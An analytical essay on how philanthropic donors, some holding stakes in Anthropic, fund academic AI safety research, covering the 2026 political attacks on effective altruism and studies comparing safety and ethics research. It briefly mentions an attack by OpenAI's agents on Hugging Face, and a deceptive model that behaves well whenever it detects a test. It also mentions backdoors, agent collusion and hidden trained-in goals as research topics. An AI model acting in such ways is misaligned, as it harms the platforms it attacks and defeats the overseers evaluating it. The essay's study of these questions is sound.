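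Open calls have widened the range of researchers more than the range of questions. The Future of Life Institute was willing to fund research on jobs and weapons as well as on machines that learn human values. The NSF and UK calls came later, when much more money was available, and both were narrower. The Alignment Project accepted proposals from any discipline, including some on policy, but required them to address the risks of AI systems acting against people's intentions. A scholar of AI ethics who studies bias in policing software could have applied to all three competitions but would have had a reasonable chance only in the first.

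A grant can go to someone new to alignment without changing their research. Bergemann and Morris may already have wanted to apply their methods to AI, in which case the grant only let them do more of it. The 41 shortlisted applicants whom the Alignment Project did not fund could serve as a comparison, like the people on MATS's waiting list. If most of the 41 go ahead with their projects using other money, the grants probably mattered less than the number of newcomers suggests.

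## Donors with stakes in AI companies and the political dispute of 2026

Some of the largest donors to research on AI risk own stakes in AI companies. They pay researchers to look for dangers in products whose success makes the donors richer or gives them more to donate. This conflict of interest drew wide attention in September 2026, when Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism as the source of alarm about AI.

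### Who owns what

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 as part of a $124 million funding round led by Jaan Tallinn. Former OpenAI employees who wanted to focus more on safety had just founded the company. Sam Bankman-Fried was another early investor, according to The Standard. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund, respectively. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017, but Forbes India reports that neither the couple nor the foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

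Forbes India put the couple's Anthropic stake at $500 million in November 2025. Forbes later estimated it at up to 0.8% of the company, according to *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Protos. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because if $500 million had been 0.8% of Anthropic, the company would have been worth $62.5 billion, and investors valued it at $380 billion only three months later. The true share is probably well below 0.8%. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the stake could have been worth between about $2 billion and $12 billion.

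It is unclear how much of Anthropic Tallinn still owns.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have far more money at stake. In January 2026 they promised to give away 80% of their wealth, Delo reports. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion, which implies that the founders own about 9% of the company. But the pledge isn't legally binding. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that the founders can withdraw it, according to the company's stock market documents.

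Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' donations of shares. About half of its employees take part in the matching, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a charitable shareholder that controls OpenAI, has a larger stake, which The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* puts at 26%.

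| Owner | Company | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through a non-profit | Anthropic | At most 0.8% | $2 billion to $12 billion |
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Anthropic | 9% | $140 billion, of which $112 billion is pledged |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | 5% | $75 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | 26% | $130 billion in late 2025 |

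### What has reached universities

None of the co-founders' pledged money is known to have reached a university group. Takvim reported in late November 2026 that none of it had been distributed. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so large gifts from them are unlikely before then.

Anthropic has offered researchers much smaller sums. In June 2025 it planned 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each for research on AI's economic effects, according to *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025). The grants would total at most $2.5 million, and none were for alignment research. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a partner in Britain's Alignment Project.

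Moskovitz and Tuna's money has reached many university groups, but most of it probably did not come from their stake in Anthropic. Their first large grants to the Oxford and Berkeley centres came years before the company existed. Anthropic's shares were also hard to sell before it went public, so the couple's grants up to then must have come mainly from other wealth.

The amounts could soon be much larger. If the co-founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit to the subject in 2026. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has said little about which organisations or issues its new fund will support.

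### How a stake could affect research

Suppose a donor has $10 billion and gives away 5% of it a year, or $500 million. A university group the donor supports then finds a serious flaw in an AI company's models, and the company's shares fall by 20%. The donor loses $200 million if a tenth of the money is in those shares, and $1.8 billion if nine-tenths of it is. At the same 5% rate, that leaves $10 million or $90 million a year less to give.

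In late 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna had a smaller share of their wealth in Anthropic than either of these invented donors, since $500 million was about 2% of their roughly $21 billion. If the stake is now worth $12 billion and their other assets haven't changed much, it makes up more than a third of their wealth. Anthropic's co-founders are probably close to the second case.

University researchers may well produce a body of work that persuades governments to restrict the most powerful models. That could cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal, though a single paper will rarely move a share price much. This conflict of interest can matter even if the donor never interferes. When Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote "Democratising Risk", some colleagues urged them not to publish it for fear of losing funding. A researcher who depends on Anthropic's founders for money could have the same fear about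 a paper that criticises Anthropic.

The conflict of interest can also make researchers' criticism of other companies look suspect. In August 2026, Redwood Research and METR, two non-profits that study risks from AI systems, published an independent investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood's funders include Coefficient Giving, whose main donors hold a stake in OpenAI's closest rival. OpenAI could reasonably point out this connection, though it doesn't make the investigation wrong.

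Some critics think the donors profit from alarm about AI. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused Anthropic of using stories of AI doom to raise the value of Moskovitz's shares, and said this helped pay for METR's favourable reviews of Anthropic. Protos reported the accusation without checking it. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies, though they give it substantial free use of their models. It also says no one has ever paid it for an assessment that names a company.

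It is unclear whether alarm about AI helps Anthropic. Warnings may make its products seem powerful and its caution valuable, but they may also lead to laws that limit what it can sell. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi and has helped choose grants for Tallinn's fund, says that Anthropic discourages its employees from talking about the danger, and argues that a company using fear as marketing would not do this. This is a fair point against a deliberate marketing plan, though a company can benefit from fear without planning to. Donors with a stake in Anthropic do have a conflict of interest, but that alone doesn't show which way they would want the research to lean.

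### What the safeguards remove

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The transfer removes the most obvious conflict, because the couple can no longer profit personally from the shares, but they will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Selling the shares and investing the money elsewhere would have removed that incentive too. The co-founders' pledge does less to reduce conflicts of interest than the couple's transfer, because the co-founders still own their shares, can change their minds, and plan to keep a fifth of their wealth.

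Disclosure lets readers judge the research with the donor's interest in mind, but here it is incomplete. Moskovitz has said that the couple's Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation", while a spokesperson told the New York Times that they went to a non-profit that the couple have not named. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists private investments only in broad categories, so it doesn't show whether Good Ventures holds the shares. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has said that they did not go to his organisation. A university researcher with a Coefficient Giving grant could tell readers that the funder's main donors have a stake in Anthropic, but not how large it is or who holds it.

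Donors who own shares in AI companies can leave decisions about individual grants to other people. Coefficient Giving leaves most of these decisions to its staff, but Tuna chairs the organisation and the staff know where the money comes from. Personal ties further weaken the separation between donors and grant decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was once the roommate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and now works for the company.

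Anthropic is setting up its own fund as a wholly owned company, so, unlike a private foundation, the fund won't have to pay out a minimum amount each year or publish tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and to keep its shares out of lobbying and political giving. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell told The New Indian Express that under this arrangement "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

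Universities' conflict-of-interest rules usually cover the financial interests of researchers and their families but not those of donors, so they offer only limited protection against a donor's influence. Long grants probably protect researchers better, because a professor whose university already holds five years of funding takes less of a risk in displeasing a donor.

### The attacks of 2026

The political attacks began before the summer's safety incidents. In April The Dossier, a right-wing newsletter, accused effective altruists of creating a fake grassroots group, Humans First, to win over conservatives. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the story, and Elon Musk called its findings "troubling".

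In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies and the government to limit the pace of development. President Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Sacks said groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules that would harm American competitiveness. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military.

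The following week a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. The adviser also called the personal ties around the Amodeis "the Anthropic knot".

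Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and her brother Dario has insisted he isn't a member of the movement. But in 2010 he was the 43rd person to take Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, and at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have taken it too, according to Takvim. The memo's author was right that the ties exist, although people can share the movement's ideas about charity without taking direction from it.

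Some of the critics also have a commercial interest in how fast AI develops. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. Sankar compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism in a post quoted by ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). Criticism also came from Democrats. One Democratic donor with an investment in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

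### The Stanford Review's case

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed allegation. It claimed to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown, with the Hugging Face attack as the opportunity. Its case rests on a sequence of events and on the connections between the people involved:

- On 23 July, two days after the newspaper says OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems.
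- On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the development of automated AI research. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.
- On 26 August METR and Redwood published their investigation. Several of its authors had worked for organisations with effective altruist funding.
- In September the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account less than a week old.
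- On 12 September Amodei published his essay, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed it within hours.

Many of the funding ties are real. Coefficient Giving is a major donor to Redwood, and Tallinn's fund supports several of the groups named. But the newspaper wrongly says that Tallinn founded and now leads the Future of Life Institute. He was one of several founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark is its president. The newspaper also links Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to the movement through their later jobs and donations, without mentioning that both had worked at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation for their interest in how AI companies behave. It also counts an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as evidence of a tie, though anyone can open one, including the movement's critics.

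The newspaper's larger problem is that ties like these would exist with or without a campaign. Coefficient Giving pays for so much of the field that almost any two AI safety groups will have it in common. Suppose a reader thinks at first that there is a 20% chance of a secret campaign. If there was one, a shared funder would certainly turn up. If there wasn't, it would still turn up 90% of the time. Finding the shared funder then raises the probability only to about 22%:

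0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.22

A message assigning people roles would be much stronger evidence. If investigators would find such a message in 30% of real campaigns, and something that looked like one in 1% of other cases, finding it would raise the probability of a real campaign from 20% to 88%. The Stanford Review presents no such message, no shared budget and no witness.

The timing is better evidence of coordination than the ties are, but it has ordinary explanations. Coxon evidently spoke to the Wall Street Journal in advance, as people with a major announcement often do. Two prominent figures in AI safety shared his posts within 15 minutes, so he may have warned them too. That would be coordination, but only on publicity for one resignation. The organisers of the open letter worked together openly. One of the two bills introduced in July was an amended version of an existing bill,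 so Congress was already working on the subject before the attack.

The attack itself also explains much of the sequence, because people did not need a campaign to persuade them that it was alarming. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter from ten members of Congress, three of them Republicans, who cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI. Musk was among those who endorsed Amodei's essay, but it would be strange to count him as part of the network, because he had helped spread The Dossier's attack on the movement five months earlier.

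The donors may still have political influence. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna support policy advocacy and lobbying on AI, and they have always been open about wanting to change what companies and governments do. People who share a funder, friends and fears may well act alike without being told to. Shared funding is a reason to check how independent university researchers' work is, but it isn't evidence that someone told them what to conclude.

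### The movement's replies

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that its members could explain them better. He also said it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, since global health and development have received much more money for many years (AFP, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

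Moskovitz and Tuna's giving supports Robinson's comparison, since global health has received the largest share of their donations so far. But the balance is changing quickly. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends mainly health charities, to $1 billion, and it expected its AI safety grants to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The GiveWell commitment is evidence against any claim that the movement has abandoned the poor, but the growth in AI safety grants may soon make Robinson's comparison out of date.

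Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, pointed out that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, which he considers a good thing. This is a reasonable reply to people who think it has a chain of command, but it doesn't address the concern about money, because a movement without a leader can still depend on one main donor.

### Whether anyone has acted on university grants

By early December 2026, no government agency, congressional committee or university was publicly known to have acted against effective altruist grants to academic AI centres because of the dispute. Bass had called for a congressional investigation of the company Anthropic and the non-profit METR, neither of them a university centre, but nothing suggests that a committee took up the idea.

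Several official actions could be mistaken for an investigation of these donors. Hawley's investigation concerns the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). In September, two Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to examine charities that oppose data centres and allegedly have ties to China, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). They also asked whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of foreign money. Coefficient Giving uses such funds for many of its grants, but the chairmen's letter was about other groups. Treasury officials were also reportedly reviewing the tax status of left-leaning organisations such as the Open Society Foundations, and members of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) objected in a letter.

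The administration has canceled research grants for political reasons. Federal agencies searched for words connected with diversity, climate change and similar subjects, then ended University of California researchers' grants without assessing each one, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding*. The reported keywords did not target AI risk. The government can't cancel a private donor's grant in this way, though it could threaten the donor's tax status or a university's federal funding. A university that feared such pressure might decline a gift, and the public would probably never hear about it.

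After the November elections, Democrats are due to take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, along with the committees that can demand documents and testimony. The Korea Times' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (2026) reports that leading Democrats want to question the heads of AI companies. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they plan to investigate. Its entries for late November deal mostly with Nvidia, but also with Google and technology companies that work for the Department of Homeland Security. A congressional investigation of effective altruist donors has therefore become less likely. But Trump will control the Treasury and the federal agencies that fund research until January 2029.

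## How far donors shape which questions are studied

Donors rarely tell alignment researchers what to study. In most cases covered so far, the donor chose the researchers or helped write a call for proposals, and the researchers then chose their own topics.

| Case | Who chose the topics | How long the money lasted | Who could end it | What researchers studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Director and staff | 19 years, from a series of grants | The philosophy faculty, which closed it | Existential risk, AI safety and governance, biosecurity |
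| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | The academics who run it | Since 2012, from several donors | The university | Misuse and governance of AI, volcanoes and other risks |
| Leverhulme Centre, Cambridge | The academics who applied | Ten years | The university, or the trust after ten years | Stories about AI, bias, tests borrowed from animal psychology |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Professors and students | Two five-year grants | The university, or the donor after each grant | How machines can learn what people want |
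| MATS | Mentors and fellows | Three months, with extensions of 6 to 12 | MATS or its main donor | Alignment, security, policy |
| FTX Future Fund | Applicants | Under nine months | The donor, whose company went bankrupt | Alignment theory, deception by language models |
| Future of Life Institute competition | Applicants, within a broad call | Up to three years | The institute | Explaining AI decisions, jobs, weapons, human values |
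| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Applicants, within a narrower call | Until 2027 for at least one project | The National Science Foundation | Safety engineering |
| The Alignment Project | Applicants, with advice from government researchers | Monthly payments tied to milestones | The UK AI Security Institute | AI systems that act against people's intentions |

None of these donors is publicly known to have withdrawn money because of what researchers found, but this is only weak evidence that the research is independent. A donor who chooses researchers carefully will rarely have a reason to withdraw, and researchers may censor themselves before any donor complains, as colleagues urged Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp to do.

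### Steering, selection and growth

Suppose a donor's records show alignment grants to two professors in 2020 and to six in 2025. The records would look the same under three different explanations. The four new recipients might have studied image recognition until the donor offered them money for alignment, which would be steering. They might already have been studying alignment with other funding, and the donor chose them for that reason, which would be selection. Or they might be former students whom the original two professors could afford to train only because of the first grants. That would be growth, where money enlarges work that would otherwise have stayed small.

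Steering is the most worrying for academic freedom, because the donor's judgement of what is worth studying replaces the researcher's. But helping some research groups grow can change a field just as much. Students and job openings follow the larger groups, so a donor can strongly affect which questions researchers study without changing any professor's mind.

Publication records can help distinguish these effects. Stuart Russell worked on learning people's preferences long before his Berkeley centre opened, which suggests selection. Students rarely have such a record, and a MATS fellow whose mentor sets the project is easier to steer than a professor who has worked on one subject for 20 years. Comparing funded students with applicants who narrowly missed the same funding, such as those on MATS's waiting list, would be more informative.

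A sudden loss of funding, such as that caused by the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, could also help show whether donors change what researchers study. Researchers who had changed subjects because of the money would tend to return to their old ones. Those who were already studying the subject when the fund chose them would continue much as before, and groups that had grown with the money would continue with fewer people. No published study seems to have followed the fund's grantees, and replacement grants from other donors would complicate the comparison.

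The best evidence of a funder's intentions usually comes from its own documents. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) gives the example of the Council for Tobacco Research, which American cigarette companies set up. In 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million for independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Lawsuits later revealed that the people who chose the grants, usually lawyers, refused proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. A list of grants would not have shown this, because it leaves out the refusals. Nobody has published comparable documents about alignment donors, whose refusals also mostly stay private.

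### How people come to AI safety

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how AI safety attracts people and spreads its ideas. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The abstract published by Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), where Ahmed presented the research, lists four activities that sustain the community: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

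These activities can influence research before anyone applies for a grant. Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows debates on online forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. By then the student has learned which problems the community takes seriously. If donors paid for the career advice and the forums, they helped form the interests they later reward. In grant records, it would look as if donors had only selected an applicant who already wanted to study the subject.

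In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that Sam Bankman-Fried's rise had prompted the study. She was also interested in how outsiders came into contact with the community. The FTX Future Fund, for example, sometimes paid for computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. She said some of them saw the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere" and did not look into the ideas behind it. Ahmed finds this troubling, but a professor who doesn't know what a donor believes is unlikely to change a project to please the donor.

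The study describes one community in depth but does not examine AI ethics or any other young field in the same way, so it can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Most new fields recruit through mentors, meetings and reading lists, though few have had a single donor pay for so much of this at once.

Early donors' most lasting influence may have been on the field's vocabulary. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that most of the influential early texts on AI risk came from Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which began with a small group of private donors. Researchers still use many of their concepts, such as "corrigibility", an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. Critics objected that only a minority of the two institutes' staff had a background in technical AI research,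 so some of the concepts might not fit real systems. Campos and Schiff also cite Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who call AI safety a "near-monoculture" and hold the rationalist movement partly responsible. If these accounts are right, fairly small donations supported a few writers while they defined the problems that much larger donations later paid others to solve.

### Comparing safety with ethics

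One way to look for donors' influence is to compare AI safety with AI ethics, which has had mostly different funders. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on safety with 1,775 on ethics. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, starting in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an existing collection, plus work from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers.

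| | Mostly in AI ethics | In both | Mostly in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Racial disparity, facial recognition, automated decisions that people can't challenge | Models that nobody can explain, poor benchmarks, weak governance, misuse | Catastrophe, hidden "backdoor" attacks, collusion between AI agents |
| Remedies | Involving the people affected, fairer decisions | Learning human values, testing for harmful behaviour | Mechanistic interpretability, monitoring a model's written reasoning |

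Even when they study the same subject, ethics and safety researchers often approach it differently. For example, both study how to explain a model's decisions, but ethics researchers have asked whether an explanation helps the affected person do something about the decision, while safety researchers have looked inside models to monitor and control them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged" from the other field. The word makes the result sound more hostile than it is, since a paper on how robots cope with unfamiliar surroundings would count as disengaged just because it had no reason to discuss fairness. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 connected them and 32 attacked the other field. Only 1.5% of ethics papers attacked the other field, though that was about four times the share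 of safety papers that did.

A language model did most of this sorting. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, their scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's (0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

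The choice of papers could exaggerate the differences between the fields. If several of the 35 laboratories and researchers specialise in mechanistic interpretability, it will look typical of AI safety even if few people elsewhere study it. The safety collection also includes preprints that have not been peer reviewed, while the ethics collection contains only conference papers. A fairness paper from a general machine learning conference would not count as ethics.

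The size of the gap also depends on what counts as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Most of the ethics papers would also be safety papers by that definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition.

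### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration instead of topics. They started with about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same field, which was 83.1%. It would be about 50% if people from two groups of roughly equal size chose co-authors at random.

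The real division is less clean than this number suggests. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 51% had written papers that matched keywords from both fields. But the calculation seems to allow for only two groups. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. With only two groups, this means that for every 100 links within safety there were about 77 within ethics and 36 between the fields:

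(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 0.83

This is the published result, so the calculation probably either left out the people who work on both subjects or assigned each of them to one side.

The method is also biased toward finding separation. It classifies people by the keywords in their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people's classifications more alike. If an ethics researcher and a safety researcher write a safety paper together, the ethics researcher gains safety keywords and comes closer to being classified as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper, so it can't correct for this bias.

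Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of researchers lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a small elite. But the figure was 52.9% in the shuffled networks, so most of this concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, not because of the divide between safety and ethics. They also found that 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. The two fields are probably separate, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

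A smaller analysis, *What holds AI safety together?*, mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers. Universities were at the centre of the network, while the leading AI companies were insular. A small group of people with several affiliations connected the rest, and many of them had moved between universities and companies. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology conference paper, reports a similar pattern. If a few people link universities to companies, they could bring a company's priorities into a university without any grant. *What holds AI safety together?* acknowledges that its results depend heavily on which papers it includes.

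None of these studies can show that money caused the differences. AI ethics drew on law, sociology and critical theory, while AI safety drew on philosophy and machine learning, so the two would probably have asked different questions whoever funded them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their analysis, though they think it may be one of the main causes of hostility between the fields. (Kasirzadeh helped choose grants for Jaan Tallinn's fund in 2025, is affiliated with Google DeepMind and received support from Schmidt Sciences, all of which fund AI research.) A better study would record who funded each paper and compare each researcher's topics before and after their first grant.

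### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. They might look for a group of artificial neurons that becomes active when a model is about to refuse a request, then switch the group off to see whether the model still refuses. The subject has become one of the most popular in AI safety, and some researchers think this is partly because funders favour it.

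Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made this charge most directly. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that the attention mechanistic interpretability gets should depend on its past results, and less on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks knows these grantmakers well, since Open Philanthropy paid for part of his doctorate. But he also has a rival approach to promote, representation engineering, which he helped develop. It studies patterns across many neurons at once instead of tracing individual parts.

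His scientific argument is that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model takes up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The article also lists results that didn't last. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in a language model that seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when they tried other data. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding some of the parts that one large model used for one task, and those parts did less well when the team slightly changed the task's format. More recently, sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's activity into simpler pieces, did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful requests. In March 2025 DeepMind announced that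 it was making this kind of work a lower priority.

There are also good scientific reasons for interpretability research. A deceptive model could behave perfectly whenever it detects a test, so watching its behaviour may never be enough to reveal the deception, but looking inside the model might. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe possible benefits for understanding, controlling and aligning models, though they warn that the same knowledge could make models more capable or help people misuse them. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance" and argued that it would also help people judge whether AI systems are sentient. His company has invested heavily in this research, but none of these arguments depends on that investment.

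Some evidence suggests that funders and Anthropic shaped the subject together. When Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on aligning AI systems in 2021, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and the best-known researcher in mechanistic interpretability, wrote the part of the call on interpretability. Applicants therefore had a reason to propose work like his, though this doesn't show that anyone changed subject to win a grant. Olah was also among the people most qualified to write that part of the call.

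Donors did not start research on mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott trace it to Google's 2015 work on image-recognition systems, and Olah also worked at Google before he moved to OpenAI and then Anthropic. Companies still employ many of the leading researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, as well as from FAR.AI and MATS, both of which Open Philanthropy has supported. Donors paid for part of the field, but companies and universities would have studied it without them.

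Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe put more weight on culture. In "Mechanistic?" (2024), they describe two communities that study the insides of language models. One grew out of research on language processing. The other formed separately, has close ties to AI safety, and popularised the word "mechanistic". Strictly, the word refers to a claim about what causes a model's behaviour, but people also use it for interpretability research in general, or to show which community they belong to. Many language researchers have adopted the label for work that resembles what they did before, so some of the apparent growth is a change of name, as it was for some winners of the 2015 grant competition.

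Saphra and Wiegreffe thought that students' demand for advisers drew some language researchers into the subject. If so, donors probably influenced those researchers indirectly, by paying for courses and fellowships where some of the students learned about the subject.

The charge that funders' taste kept interpretability research going would be easier to test now that results have disappointed some of its supporters. DeepMind's team, which doesn't rely on outside grants, has changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later post by Neel Nanda of DeepMind and others, warns that "it is easy to do research that doesn't make real progress" and recommends checking methods against practical tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model. If donors' enthusiasm sustained the research, groups that depend on grants should have been slower to change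 course than DeepMind. Nobody seems to have checked, and Hendrycks and Hiscott don't say how much donors spent.

The donors probably sped up the growth of mechanistic interpretability. They may have influenced which methods researchers used more than which questions they studied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields wanted to understand opaque models, but that almost only safety researchers traced the circuits inside them.

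### Gebru's criticism and the question of neglect

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In November 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed, she argued in Wired that effective altruism was pushing a "dangerous brand of 'AI safety'". She wrote that money from a few billionaires had drawn research towards an imagined superintelligence and away from the people whom existing systems harm. She also objected that the movement had helped finance the companies racing to build more powerful systems.

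The usual reply is that donors paid for alignment research because mainstream funders had neglected it. It also seems unlikely that donations to AI safety took much money directly from AI ethics. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given more to global health than to any other cause, so with no interest in AI risk they would probably have bought more malaria nets rather than funded research on biased algorithms. AI ethics also had other funders. Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF) put $20 million into research on fairness in AI, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. That is almost twice the $10.9 million that the NSF later announced for safe learning systems with Open Philanthropy's help.

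The reply is weaker for things that safety and ethics do compete for. A doctoral student can write only one thesis, and a government minister has time to hear only a few warnings about AI. Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for this concern that talent and attention, like money, are finite. The claim that AI safety is neglected is also out of date now that Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to it in a year. Apparent neglect can also be rejection, since some academics had looked at alignment research and thought it was poor.

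The reply also doesn't address Gebru's complaint about AI companies. Some donors funded both research on the dangers of AI and companies building it. Tallinn funded Anthropic, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. But OpenAI has since raised far more from investors, so the grant can't explain much of its growth.

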